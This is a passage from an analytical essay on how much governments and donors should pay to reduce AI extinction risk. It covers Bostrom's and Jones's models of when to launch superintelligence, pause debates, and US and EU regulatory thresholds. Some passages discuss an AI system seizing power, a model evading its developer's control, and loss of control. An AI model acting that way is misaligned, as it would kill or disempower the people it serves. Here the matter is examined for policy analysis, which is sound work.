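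This leaves a lot of room between the two positions. In *The Precipice*, Ord suggested that the world might eventually spend 1% of its output on existential risk. He thought this was close to Shulman and Thornley's proposal, until Thornley pointed out that their $400 billion covers ten years. For the United States, 1% of GDP would be about $3.1 trillion over a decade, nearly eight times as much. That would be a large new budget item, but voters could plausibly accept it, and it is far smaller than the sacrifices that Shulman and Thornley warn about.

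The reason to go beyond what voters want for themselves is that future people can't take part in politics or markets, as Barrett and Schmidt note in *Longtermist political philosophy*. Gregory and Maheshwari argue that the institutions longtermists would need to protect future people are incompatible with democracy. They have in mind expert panels that can veto elected officials, and decisions that only a 90% majority can reverse. Their objection is much weaker against a refuge programme or an AI safety budget that the next government can cancel.

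### Donors who can save a life for $5,000

Spending on AI risk has to meet a much harder test for a donor than for a government, because a donor can save lives elsewhere for far less than a government would pay. When Lifland wrote in 2022, the charity evaluator GiveWell estimated that global health work, such as handing out bed nets against malaria, could save a life for about $4,500. At $5,000 per life, the $7 million that the American government would pay to prevent one death, on a cautious estimate, would save 1,400 people.

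Shulman and Thornley's package looks poor by this standard, even if the donor counts everyone in the world and doesn't discount. Cutting the risk of a disaster that kills 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points saves 5 million lives on average. At $400 billion, that is $80,000 per life, 16 times the charity's price. With their preferred 0.5-point cut, it is $16,000, still three times the charity's price. The $10 billion AI programme has to save 2 million lives on average to match the charity, so it has to cut the risk by 0.04 points. That is about 1/26 of Ord's AI risk for a decade, whereas the American government needs a cut of only 1/680 of that risk.

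Alexander argues that work on existential risk nevertheless doesn't require longtermism. He writes that AI might kill you and everyone you know, and that people can care about that without caring about the year 30,000. He thinks longtermists and thoughtful people with shorter horizons would rarely disagree in practice. A 1 in 1,000,000 chance of preventing the apocalypse is worth 7,000 lives, which would cost about $30 million to save through global health charities. He thinks $30 million spent on existential risk could probably do much better than 1 in 1,000,000. Holden Karnofsky similarly says on his blog, Cold Takes, that he would work on AI risk even if far fewer people were at stake, because the risk is so large and neglected. He is less sure the work would be worth the effort if the risk were small.

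Lifland, a forecaster, checked the numbers, starting from an estimate by 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, that another $100 million a year would remove 1% of the risk from AI. Over 30 years, that is $3 billion for a 0.1-percentage-point cut in the risk, or $375 per life, a twelfth of GiveWell's figure. For biological risk, he found a paper whose numbers implied $104,000 per life, but he used $1,000 because the paper called its estimate conservative. Depending on which figure is right, work on pandemics could be much better or much worse than bed nets.

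A commenter pointed out that these figures are too favourable, because many people alive today will die of other causes before a catastrophe happens. The average person now alive has about 32.5 years left, so if the risk is spread evenly over a hundred years, only about a third of present people would live to see the catastrophe. That triples the cost per present life saved, to about $1,150 for AI and $3,100 for biological risk. Both are still below $4,500, but a fairly small error could push the biological figure above it.

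Lifland was also unconvinced that $30 million could easily cut the risk by much more than 1 in 1,000,000. At that rate, a cut of 0.01 percentage points would cost $3 billion, three times the most that one proposed fund hoped to pay. That gap is well within the error of these estimates.

The cost per life will also probably rise. Another commenter, who had written about this for 80,000 Hours, thought the first $1 billion spent on existential risk was very cost-effective. But he expected total spending to reach at least tens of billions over the next few decades, and returns to be 10 to 100 times lower by then. That would raise Lifland's $375 per life to between $3,750 and $37,500, and in most of that range bed nets save a life for less. The table shows how much a donor has to value the future for a cut in extinction risk to match a charity that saves a life for $5,000.

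| Cost of cutting extinction risk by 1 point | Cost per present life saved | Value of the future needed, compared with all present lives |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $125 | None |
| $100 billion | $1,250 | None |
| $400 billion | $5,000 | None |
| $1 trillion | $12,500 | 1.5 times |
| $4 trillion | $50,000 | 9 times |
| $11.7 trillion | $146,000 | 28 times |

The last row shows the most the US government should pay on the cautious inputs, counting only Americans' lives. At that price, the government should make the purchase, but a donor who places no value on future people should not. For a donor who accepts the total view, about 105 billion future people living for 70 years each would be enough to justify it. If low birth rates mean only 20 to 30 billion more people are ever born, the future is worth 5 to 8 times all present lives, and that donor should pay between $2.4 trillion and $3.6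 trillion per point.

In his exchange with Lifland, Alexander said his own view rested on extinction being extra bad, even compared with many billions of deaths. That reason goes beyond the deaths of people alive today, and Lifland thinks advocates who hold this view should say so when they ask others to work on the problem. MacAskill thinks any agreement between longtermists and people who care only about the near term could easily break down as more money goes into reducing existential risk or as the evidence changes.

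Donors who count only present people can also pay for advocacy. Suppose a government could cut the risk of extinction by 0.01 percentage points for $10 billion. That would save 800,000 lives on average, at $12,500 each, so a donor would do better to buy bed nets than to fund the programme directly. But if a $100 million campaign could persuade the government to fund it, paying for the campaign would save more lives on average than buying bed nets if it had more than a 2.5% chance of success. This calculation treats the taxpayers' $10 billion as free, which is fair only if the government would otherwise have spent it on something that did much less good.

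## Whether to delay advanced AI when only present people count

A government can try to make AI safer by funding research or by making companies build powerful systems more slowly. The calculations so far have mostly covered the cost of research. Delay deprives people of whatever AI would have done for their health and income in the meantime. If the technology would have cured diseases, some people would die waiting, and a count limited to present people must also include those deaths.

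To be worthwhile, delaying advanced AI can require a far larger cut in risk than spending money on safety does. Nick Bostrom notes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that about 170,000 people die every day. That is 62 million a year, or 0.8% of everyone alive. If advanced AI would end all of these deaths as soon as it arrived, a year's delay would help present people only if it cut the risk of extinction by about 0.8 percentage points. On Shulman and Thornley's cautious inputs, the $10 billion AI programme has to cut the risk by only 0.00085 points, about 900 times less. Even if AI would prevent just a tenth of the deaths, a year's delay would have to cut the risk by about 90 times as much as the programme.

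### How much extinction risk faster growth is worth

Before he estimated how much to spend on safety, Charles Jones asked in *The AI Dilemma* (2024) when people should keep advancing a technology that could make them much richer or kill them all. The figures below come from the working-paper version, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023).

In Jones's simplest model, AI raises consumption by 10% a year for as long as people run it, and each year of running it carries a 1% chance of extinction, a figure he made up for illustration. If a year of life is worth v years of consumption, the expected loss from another year is 1% of v, so the 10% gain is worth the risk until v reaches 10. Jones puts v at 6 for Americans today, because a year of life is worth about $250,000 to them and they consume about $40,000 a year. If the risk were 2% a year, they should stop when v reaches 5, and since v is already above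 that, they should never switch the AI on.

How long they should run it at a 1% risk depends on their risk aversion, which determines how fast v rises as they get richer. If risk aversion is 1, v takes 40 years to reach 10. By then people are 55 times richer and have taken a one-in-three chance of extinction. If risk aversion is 2, they should stop after 4.5 years, when they are 57% richer and have taken a 4% risk. If it is 3, they should stop after 2.4 years.

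The answers differ so much because a risk aversion above 1 limits how good consumption can make life. At a risk aversion of 2, the satisfaction from consuming c times today's average is 7 − 1/c, the same kind of rule as the 8 − 1/c used earlier. The average American already gets 6, and infinite consumption would give her only 7. At a risk aversion of 1 there is no limit, so enough growth can justify almost any gamble.

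This model assumes that the economy stops growing when the AI is off. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, instead assumes that the economy still grows at an ordinary 2%. In one case, this shortens the best length of time to run the AI from 37 years to 15.

Jones's richer model includes ordinary growth. People choose once between never using AI and adopting it permanently, and adoption carries a single, immediate risk of extinction. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years. With AI, consumption either grows by 10% a year or becomes infinite at once, and the death rate either stays the same or halves. The table shows the highest extinction risk worth accepting.

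| Risk aversion | 10% growth, same death rate | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption, same death rate | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

At a risk aversion of 2 or 3, even infinite consumption justifies only a small risk of extinction, but doubling life expectancy justifies a risk of more than one in four. Jones explains that longer lives and extinction risk are measured in the same units. There is a limit to the satisfaction people can get from extra consumption, while extra years of life are as good as the years they already have.

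Jones adds up the welfare of everyone alive at each date, including people born later, but births affect his formula only by offsetting the discount rate. Leaving them out and discounting at 1% a year gives the same cut-offs, so the table also applies when only present people count. If later generations get more weight, the effect depends on whether AI improves medicine. At a risk aversion of 2, the cut-off without medical gains falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, while the cut-off with them rises from 30% to 91%, because later people would live longer too.

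### Bostrom's comparison of life expectancies

Bostrom is best known for arguing that the far future matters enormously, but here he counts only people now alive. He compares building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. He prefers this comparison to Russian roulette because everyone now alive will die anyway without better medicine.

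His simplest model compares launching superintelligence today with never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, he assumes that rejuvenation treatments keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old today, roughly 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch kills everyone with probability x, it raises life expectancy when:

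(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%. If life after the launch were also twice as good, the limit would be 98.6%. If the treatments added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%, or 67% if life were also twice as good.

In the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says it would be highly misleading to read the paper's life-expectancy model as showing that a 97% risk is acceptable. The model shows only that life expectancy goes up. It treats 1,400 years of life as exactly 35 times as valuable as 40, and it leaves out the option of waiting.

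Nearly all of the tolerance for risk comes from the medical benefits of AI. We can put Bostrom's death rates into Jones's formula, with a risk aversion of 2 and a 1% discount rate. If AI only speeds up growth to 10% a year, the highest acceptable risk is about 6%. If AI also cuts the death rate from one in 40 a year to one in 1,400, it rises to about 72%.

### How long to wait for safer systems

Waiting lets researchers make the launch safer, but some people die in the meantime. Bostrom assumes that 2.5% of people (one in 40) die each year until the launch and that the risk of disaster falls by a constant percentage each year. The best time to launch is when one more year of waiting would cost as much as it gains, which happens when:

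risk = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + λ)

Here m₀ is the death rate before the launch, m₁ is the death rate after it, and λ is the rate at which the risk falls. If the risk falls by 10% a year, λ is about 10.5% and the formula gives a threshold of 18.6%. People should wait if the risk is higher than that and launch if it is lower.

Suppose a launch today would have a 50% chance of killing everyone, and the risk falls by 10% a year.

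| Years waited | People still alive | Risk at launch | Chance of getting the long life | Expected years left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50% | 50% | 700 |
| 9.4 | 79% | 18.6% | 64% | 910 |
| 20 | 61% | 6.1% | 57% | 813 |
| 30 | 47% | 2.1% | 46% | 668 |

The best delay is 9.4 years. After a 30-year delay, the launch is nearly safe, but more than half of the people it was meant to save have died, and the average person would have done slightly better with the coin flip.

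Bostrom then adds complications one at a time. The table shows the best length of delay for several combinations of initial risk and yearly safety progress. Each column keeps the changes from the columns before it.

| Initial risk | Yearly fall in risk | Counting years of life | Discounting at 3% | Life twice as good after launch | Diminishing returns to life |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 8 months | 2.6 years | none | 1.1 years |
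| 50% | 1% | none | 29 years | none | 4.4 years |
| 50% | 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
| 80% | 1% | 14 years | 76 years | 27 years | 32 years |
| 80% | 10% | 13.8 years | 15.8 years | 11.1 years | 12.5 years |

Discounting lengthens the wait because most of the benefit lies centuries away. A better life after the launch shortens it, since each year of waiting is a year of the worse life. Diminishing returns make the calculation more cautious, because ten extra years matter more to someone with 30 years left than to someone with 1,390. Few people, for example, would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them. Even so, if the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best time to launch is when there is still a 20.6% chance of killing everyone.

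The assumed death rate overstates how many people would die during a delay. A constant rate of 2.5% a year gives an average of 40 years left to live, but only 0.8% of people now die each year, because most are young and their deaths are decades away. Using 0.8% lowers the risk at which launching becomes the best choice from 18.6% to 6.4%. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait becomes about 11 years instead of 8 months. If it starts at 50%, the best wait is about 19 years instead of 9.4. These waits are somewhat too long, since the death rate of people now alive will rise as they age. Bostrom warns readers not to fixate on the exact numbers, but a government would mostly want to know whether the best wait is a few months or a decade.

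The best launch date also differs from person to person. People who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so they should prefer an earlier launch. Many theories of fairness give extra weight to the worse off, and Bostrom concludes that these theories favour launching sooner. An exception is the view that about seventy years is a full life and more adds little. The young would then have much more to lose than the old, and the best wait would be significantly longer. Bostrom rejects this view because people's low expectations of old age come from illness and loneliness, which the treatments would presumably remove. He also cites a study of hospital patients over 80, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

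### A short pause at the end

Bostrom's later models replace steady safety progress with a rate that changes over time. Researchers can study only weaker systems until developers have one capable of superintelligence. They can then test that system and use it to help with safety research. In one scenario, the system already exists, and the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for five years, and 2% a year after that. The best pause before launch is then 3.6 months if the risk starts at 5%, 1.3 years if it starts at 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years if it starts at 80%.

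A 1.3-year pause ends exactly when the fast progress does, and a 6.3-year pause ends when the moderate progress does. The best pause length therefore depends heavily on how long Bostrom assumes each stage will last, and there is no evidence yet for those assumptions.

If people can also choose how quickly to reach the capable system, it is often best to hurry. Suppose the system is five years away, the risk starts at 20%, and it falls by only 5% a year until the system exists. The best choice would be to skip those five years, if that were possible, and then pause for 1.3 years. Bostrom summarizes this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In another version, developers run safety tests during the pause and launch earlier or later depending on the results.

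Bostrom warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. If it comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause when it matters. If it exempts national security, development may move to the military. If chips and algorithms keep improving in the meantime, the end of the pause could bring a sudden and dangerous jump in capability. A temporary pause could also become permanent, or require enforcement that makes the world more authoritarian. He is most comfortable with a pause in which the leading developer uses its lead to work on safety, because such a pause ends when a competitor catches up. He thinks an international ban is the most likely to become permanent.

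A commenter objected that many of these warnings describe pauses that fail, and so don't show that racing ahead is safer. That is a good reply to the worry that development would continue elsewhere, but it doesn't answer the worry that a successful pause could become permanent.

Bostrom says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. It leaves out the interests of future generations, which he set aside for later work, and what he calls arcane considerations, such as digital minds with moral status, alien civilisations and the possibility that we live in a simulation.

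### Objections to Bostrom's argument

Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, calls Bostrom's position abhorrent. He complains that Bostrom reaches reckless conclusions and can then disown them by saying they come from a perspective he doesn't fully hold. When a commenter made a similar point on the forum, Bostrom agreed that people might well quote the paper that way. He said he doesn't endorse the perspective as the whole truth, but thinks it is worth working out because it could be part of a more plausible view.

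Häggström also thinks it is unfair to impose the risk without people's consent. A heart patient chooses surgery for himself, while a launch puts everyone at risk, including those who would refuse. He wants the consent of a solid majority of the world's population and notes that Bostrom doesn't mention consent at all. Bostrom doesn't seem to have answered him directly, but he replied to a related complaint on the forum by saying that a patient who makes his own decision can still use an analysis of the trade-offs, and that such an analysis is useful whoever ought to decide about AI. This is true, but it doesn't address the unfairness. By Bostrom's own account, a 20-year-old and an 80-year-old should want different launch dates, so any date exposes some people to a risk that is bad for them.

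Another objection, from the AI researcher Jan Kulveit, is that people now alive want more than long and pleasant lives for themselves. They also want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Bostrom replied that concern for children favours a later launch, but concern for ageing parents favours an earlier one, and he expects the two to roughly cancel. He accepted that people want the world to continue, but said this belongs in the analysis of existential risk that he had left for later.

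Even a modest concern for later generations can justify a much longer delay. One commenter rebuilt Bostrom's model, finding a wrong entry in one of his tables, and assumed that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of later generations. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, they would wait 11 years instead of 8 months, and would expect to live another 1,008 years instead of 1,120.

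The assumed medical gains are also open to doubt. Bostrom told commenters that he had picked 1,400 years somewhat arbitrarily, to show that life expectancy can rise even at high levels of risk, and that his later models take more into account. But all of his main models assume that everyone gets the treatment. If only a tenth of people got it and the rest lived 40 more years, the average would be 176 years, and the highest risk that raises life expectancy would fall from 97% to 77%. If only one in a hundred got it, that limit would fall to 25%, and any risk would lower life expectancy for the other 99.

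Medicine might also improve without superintelligence. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, the death rate falls to one in 1,400 a year before the launch, and the best pause when the initial risk is 50% lengthens from 1.3 years to 6.3. A commenter objected that he doesn't estimate how likely this is. Bostrom replied that progress against ageing has been slow, but that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, which is another reason to pause late. Other commenters worried that a bad launch could leave people in permanent servitude, which the models can't represent because death is their worst outcome.

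### Greenblatt and Habryka on long pauses

Before Bostrom's paper, Ryan Greenblatt had debated a similar question online with Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong. Habryka thinks building superintelligence would probably kill everyone, and he supports slowing it down. But he argued that the case for slowing down looks much weaker if future people don't matter. The priority would then be to greatly extend the lives of people now alive, and AI is probably the best way to do that. If a safe system took more than fifty years to build, most people alive today would die first, so they should have taken any earlier gamble on AI with less than a 50% chance of extinction.

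He also criticised a rule he attributes to people who hold this view, which is to slow AI down only if each year of delay cuts extinction risk by more than one percentage point. Accepting a 1% risk every year to get the benefits sooner would give humanity a 63% chance of going extinct within a century.

Greenblatt replied that humanity wouldn't have to keep accepting it. He expects superintelligence to be the only big trade-off between human control of the future and longer lives for people now alive, so there would be no further gambles once it is settled. He also thought the 1% rule would rarely affect the policies he wants now. He gave about a 7% chance that the world will ever respond as strongly, in spending and delay combined, as even this rule would justify. On his estimates of the risk, the rule easily justifies huge investments in safety. It probably also justifies a delay of about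 ten years before building wildly superhuman systems, especially if AI at the level of human experts could reduce deaths in the meantime. He agreed that the rule would not support the much longer pauses that some advocates want.

A simple calculation shows how far they disagree. Habryka used a rough table from ChatGPT, in which 8% of people now alive die within ten years and 86% within fifty. If a launch today had a 50% chance of killing everyone, a ten-year delay would give more people the long life as long as it cut the risk to below about 46%. If the risk today were 20%, the delay would have to cut it to about 13%. A fifty-year pause is much harder to justify. Even if it removed all the danger, only 14% of present people would be alive to benefit, so it would be worthwhile only if a launch today were more than 86% likely to kill everyone. The table's 86% looks too high, since half of people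 are now about 30 or younger and many of them will live past 80. But the same reasoning applies to any figure, so if 60% of present people would die before a pause ended, the pause could increase the number who get the long life only if the risk today were above 60%.

Habryka puts the risk well above 50%, so a long pause might be justified even if only present people counted, a view he rejects. He thought that on this view it would probably still be right to slow AI down a little, but some of the measures he supports would be harmful. Another participant suggested spending the AI industry's research money, which he estimated at about $200 billion a year, on ageing research instead. Habryka doubted this would work as well, because humanity isn't very good at turning money into medical progress.

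### If a failed launch leaves survivors

Jones notes that his formula treats the death of 10% of people the same as a 10% chance of extinction, because each person faces the same risk either way. He adds that many people think extinction is worse, and that counting it as worse would lower his cut-offs.

Bostrom also suggests in a footnote that the risk can be read as the share of humanity that a launch is expected to kill. A commenter pointed out that if a 97% chance of killing everyone raises life expectancy, so does a launch that is certain to kill 97% of people and gives the other 3% their 1,400 years. Bostrom replied that killing a random part of the population may differ morally from letting technology advance, even if the expected results are the same. He added that some people care about unequal outcomes as well as unequal chances.

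The footnote's argument holds only if the survivors of a disaster still get the long life, which is far from certain. An AI system that seized power and killed half of humanity might give the other half excellent medicine, or just leave them alive. If people defeated the system after heavy losses, they might be too frightened to build another. The table shows the best delay when a launch today has a 50% chance of disaster, the risk falls by 10% a year, and the death rate is Bostrom's 2.5%.

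| Mortality share in a disaster | Best wait if survivors get 1,400 years | Best wait if survivors get 40 years |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9.4 years | 9.4 years |
| 90% | 8.4 years | 9.3 years |
| 56% (five-ninths) | 3.8 years | 9.2 years |
| 50% | 2.8 years | 9.2 years |
| 25% | none | 9.2 years |

If a disaster would kill half of all people instead of everyone, and the survivors would still get much longer lives from better medicine, most of the case for delaying AI disappears. If the survivors would not get those longer lives, the case barely changes, because someone who lives 40 more years instead of 1,400 loses nearly as much as someone who dies at once. On Bostrom's assumptions, a disaster that killed nobody but ended the hope of better medicine would also justify a delay of about nine years.

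## What governments count when they regulate AI

Shulman and Thornley argue partly from consistency. The US government already pays to prevent road deaths, so by its own standards it should pay to prevent far more deaths in a catastrophe. This argument loses force if the government stops following those standards, and it has weakened several of them since January 2025.

### Cost-benefit analysis by presidential order

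Presidents, not Congress, created the general requirement that agencies compare costs with benefits. In 1981, Ronald Reagan told agencies to regulate only if the benefits to society outweighed the costs, and to analyse every rule with an effect of $100 million a year or more. Bill Clinton replaced his order in 1993 with Executive Order 12866, which is still in force. It requires benefits to justify costs and lets agencies consider benefits they can't easily measure. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the White House's Office of Management and Budget, reviews the agencies' analyses.

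The order covers rules that agencies write, so it doesn't apply to most of what Shulman and Thornley propose, which is spending that Congress decides when it votes on budgets. It doesn't bind state legislatures either. Roughly half of the rules that OIRA does review concern taxes or transfers such as Social Security. Leiserson argues in *Reforming regulation* that cost-benefit analysis makes no sense for these rules, because it counts the money that changes hands as having no net effect.

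President Trump has kept Clinton's order but added others that work against it. Executive Order 14192, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025), directs agencies to identify ten existing rules for repeal whenever they propose a new one, and to offset the new rule's costs with savings from the old ones. OIRA's *Accounting Methods under EO 14192* compares costs with cost savings, using a 7% discount rate, and doesn't include deaths prevented in either.

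Suppose an AI safety rule cost companies $1 billion a year and prevented 1,000 deaths a year, a benefit worth $14.2 billion at the current value of a statistical life (VSL). The agency that wrote it would still have to find $1 billion of savings elsewhere, the same amount as for a rule that saved nobody. But the order exempts rules that concern national security, which might include AI rules aimed at biological weapons or cyberattacks.

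Fraas, Lutter and Viscusi (2026), in *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism*, say these policies effectively replace the old test with a much narrower one. They also criticise an October 2025 memo from OIRA's acting head, which drops analysis requirements for some repeals and cuts the time for reviewing them. Stuart Shapiro, a public policy scholar, notes in *Another Blow to Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2025) that even before Trump, presidents' preferences almost always won when they conflicted with the analysis. He thinks earlier presidents, unlike Trump, at least tried to look as if they respected the analysis.

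A favourable benefit-cost ratio has never been enough to get a US federal programme adopted. It can help a programme the president already likes and embarrass officials who oppose that programme.

### Circular A-4 goes back to 2003

Executive Order 14192 also required the budget office to return to the 2003 version of Circular A-4. According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A4* (2023), the 2023 version applied to proposed rules from March 2024, but to most final rules only from January 2025, the month Trump ordered its withdrawal.

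The 2% discount rate was also dropped. Sidley's *President Trump's Executive Order Seeks to Reduce Federal Regulation* (2025), a law firm's briefing, says that rate had significantly raised the value of distant and speculative benefits. The change makes little difference to the $400 billion package, whose benefits arrive within a decade. On Shulman and Thornley's cautious inputs, the package is worth about $1.04 trillion at 2%, $945 billion at 3% and $646 billion at 7%, so it passes a cost-benefit test at all three rates. The 2023 version also gave agencies more room to count effects abroad. Losing that weakens a case based on 8 billion lives, but not Shulman and Thornley's, which counts only Americans.

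The economist W. Kip Viscusi, who helped develop the government's use of the VSL, reviewed the 2023 draft for the budget office. In *Viscusi Circular A-4 Peer Review Comments and Guidance for Future Revisions* (2025), he objects most strongly to the draft's distributional weights, which treated a dollar as worth more if it went to a poorer household. He says that using one average VSL already helps the poor, because it values the safety of a worker near the bottom of the income scale at 1.9 times what that worker would pay for it.

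Some of his other advice would matter more for AI. He wants agencies to use the mean estimate of a risk instead of its upper bound. Officials then couldn't base a budget on the worst case, but they would still have to take alarming forecasts into account. If nine forecasters put a risk at 1% and a tenth puts it at 50%, the median is 1% and the mean is 5.9%. He also thinks that if Americans care about people abroad, agencies should count that concern as a benefit to the United States. The same reasoning would support counting their concern for future generations.

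When an agency can't quantify a benefit, the 2003 circular recommends a "threshold" analysis, which calculates how large the benefit would have to be for the rule to break even. The Department of Homeland Security has used this approach for counter-terrorism rules because nobody knows how many attacks would happen without them. The break-even risk reductions for AI work the same way, so an official could present them under the rules now in force without claiming to know the probability of an AI disaster.

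### What judges ask for

Courts don't enforce Executive Order 12866, which says it creates no rights anyone can sue over. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026) explains that an agency that skips the cost-benefit analysis answers to the president. Courts do enforce statutes, and in 2001 the Supreme Court ruled that the Clean Air Act forbids the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to consider costs when it sets national air quality standards. Congress had told the agency to protect public health with an adequate margin of safety.

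Congress could write an AI law in the same way, and regulators would not need to put a value on the lives at stake. Such a law could be stricter than any cost-benefit test, or unworkable. When Congress required an "ample margin of safety" against toxic air pollutants, the only acceptable limit for many of them seemed to be zero, and the EPA had issued only eight standards by 1990. Congress then switched to standards based on the best available technology. The safe level of extinction risk is presumably also zero, so an AI law with this wording could be just as hard to put into practice.

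Judges also expect agencies to give reasons and deal with the evidence. The legal scholar Caroline Cecot argues in The Regulatory Review's *Benefit-Cost Analysis Under Threat* that courts needn't decide whether a rule is worth its costs, but should insist that agencies treat costs and benefits evenly. Viscusi warns that citing the budget office's guidance won't protect an agency's discount rate in court unless economic evidence supports the rate. A costly AI rule based on one survey's extinction estimate would be much harder to defend.

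### The EPA stops pricing cleaner air

In a rule on emissions from new gas turbines released on January 12, 2026, the EPA estimated the costs to companies but put no dollar value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone. Under President Biden, it had estimated that its proposed version would bring health benefits worth up to $670 million. The agency said its old method had given the public "a false sense of precision", and that it would keep estimating the tons of pollution avoided but would not put a dollar value on the health effects until it trusted the modelling enough (Reilly, 2026, *EPA drops consideration of life-saving impacts from air pollution rule*).

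According to Carrier Management, an insurance trade publication, Viscusi said that if the EPA went through with this, it would "undermine the rationale for all health, safety and environmental regulations". He called the use of a zero value for expected lives saved unprecedented, and noted that air pollution rules account for most of the mortality benefits of recent EPA regulations. The agency replied to critics that not putting a dollar value on an effect doesn't mean ignoring it. Cecot counters in her essay that leaving out the largest benefit while still pricing the costs makes any rule look worse. She also quotes the economist Alan Krupnick as saying that costs are uncertain too.

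The EPA's reason would apply far more strongly to AI estimates. Researchers have studied deaths from particle pollution for decades, but nobody has observed deaths from an AI takeover. An official who considers the air pollution evidence too uncertain to put a dollar value on could easily say the same of Ord's 10%.

The decision is narrower than some headlines suggested, though. It covers two pollutants at one agency, which calls it temporary, and Arnold & Porter point out that the turbine limits never depended on weighing costs against health benefits. Although the EPA listed the valuation of early deaths among its uncertainties, the Department of Transportation's $14.2 million value of a statistical life took effect two months later. The US government therefore still puts a dollar value on road deaths while declining to put one on deaths from dirty air. This weakens the appeal to consistency,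 because agencies share less of a common standard. It doesn't affect the argument from willingness to pay, since Americans would pay as much as before to avoid dying.

### Fifty deaths or a billion dollars

Lawmakers have regulated advanced AI to prevent harms far smaller than human extinction. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its heaviest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a plan for assessing and reducing "catastrophic risk". The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must contribute by giving expert-level help with chemical, biological,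 radiological or nuclear weapons, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading its developer's or user's control.

New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, set the threshold for "critical harm" at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on amendments that brought the law much closer to California's.

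The European Union's AI Act does not tie its strictest duties on general-purpose models to a number of deaths. The duties apply to models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act defines by a model's significant impact on the EU market, through its reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses this risk. The developer must evaluate the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents, which can include a single death.

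| Text | Harm it names | Deaths | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Catastrophic risk | More than 50, including serious injuries | More than $1 billion |
| New York, RAISE Act as first passed | Critical harm | 100 or more, including serious injuries | At least $1 billion |
| EU AI Act | Serious incident | 1 | Serious harm to property or the environment |
| 2023 statement on AI risk | Extinction | Everyone | Not given |

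Shulman and Thornley's global catastrophe, at 5 billion deaths, is 100 million times larger than California's threshold. The American thresholds roughly match the usual dollar value placed on a life. If 50 deaths are as serious as $1 billion in damage, each is worth $20 million, and if 100 deaths are, each is worth $10 million. The Department of Transportation's value of a statistical life lies between the two. The match is probably a coincidence of round numbers, since the laws count serious injuries along with deaths.

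A law with a low threshold can be worth its cost even if there is no danger of extinction. Suppose complying with it costs the industry $100 million a year. At $14.2 million per life, the law breaks even if it prevents one disaster with 50 deaths about every seven years, or if it cuts about 1 in 4.7 million from the yearly chance of a disaster that kills a tenth of Americans.

A drawback of low thresholds is that they don't distinguish between 60 deaths and 8 billion. A company's plan must cover any risk above the threshold, but a developer could reasonably put most of its effort into the smaller disasters, which are easier to foresee and test for, and still comply. Someone who thinks nearly all the expected deaths come from an AI takeover would want the law to address severity in more detail.

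The laws also differ on disempowerment. Under California's law, a model that escapes control poses a catastrophic risk only if it could cause enough deaths or damage to pass the threshold. The EU's code of practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, lists loss of control as a systemic risk in its own right, so a peaceful takeover would fit the European wording more easily.

The European Commission's 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act is probably the closest thing to an official cost-benefit analysis of these rules. It estimated that compliance would add about €6,000 to €7,000 to the cost of a typical high-risk system priced at €170,000. But it focused on uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and did not estimate the value of preventing a catastrophe. Legislators added the duties for general-purpose models later, during negotiations.

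### Warning about extinction

In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed it, as did Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Because the statement is only one sentence long, people could sign it even if they disagreed about how likely extinction was, how it would happen and how to prevent it. Pandemics and nuclear war would probably leave survivors.

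People can support both the extinction warning and laws that cover smaller disasters. Anthropic's chief executive had signed the warning, and the company endorsed SB 53, which covers risks of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The law's threshold can be lower because a statute needs a harm that a regulator can recognise, rather than one chosen to make the public care.

In the discussion of Shulman and Thornley's draft, Ord wrote that cost-benefit analysis has some sway over routine choices by civil servants, who have to apply such tests, but little over voters or politicians. He said many people find it boring or even repellent. He thought concern for future generations could be more motivating, and Thornley had no objection to appealing to that concern to win support.

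The history of pricing lives supports Ord's view. Voters dislike a low price on life and may not like a high one much better. Arnold & Porter recall that newspapers attacked the Reagan administration in 1985 for putting too low a value on life. In 2026, newspapers attacked Trump's EPA for putting no value on it.

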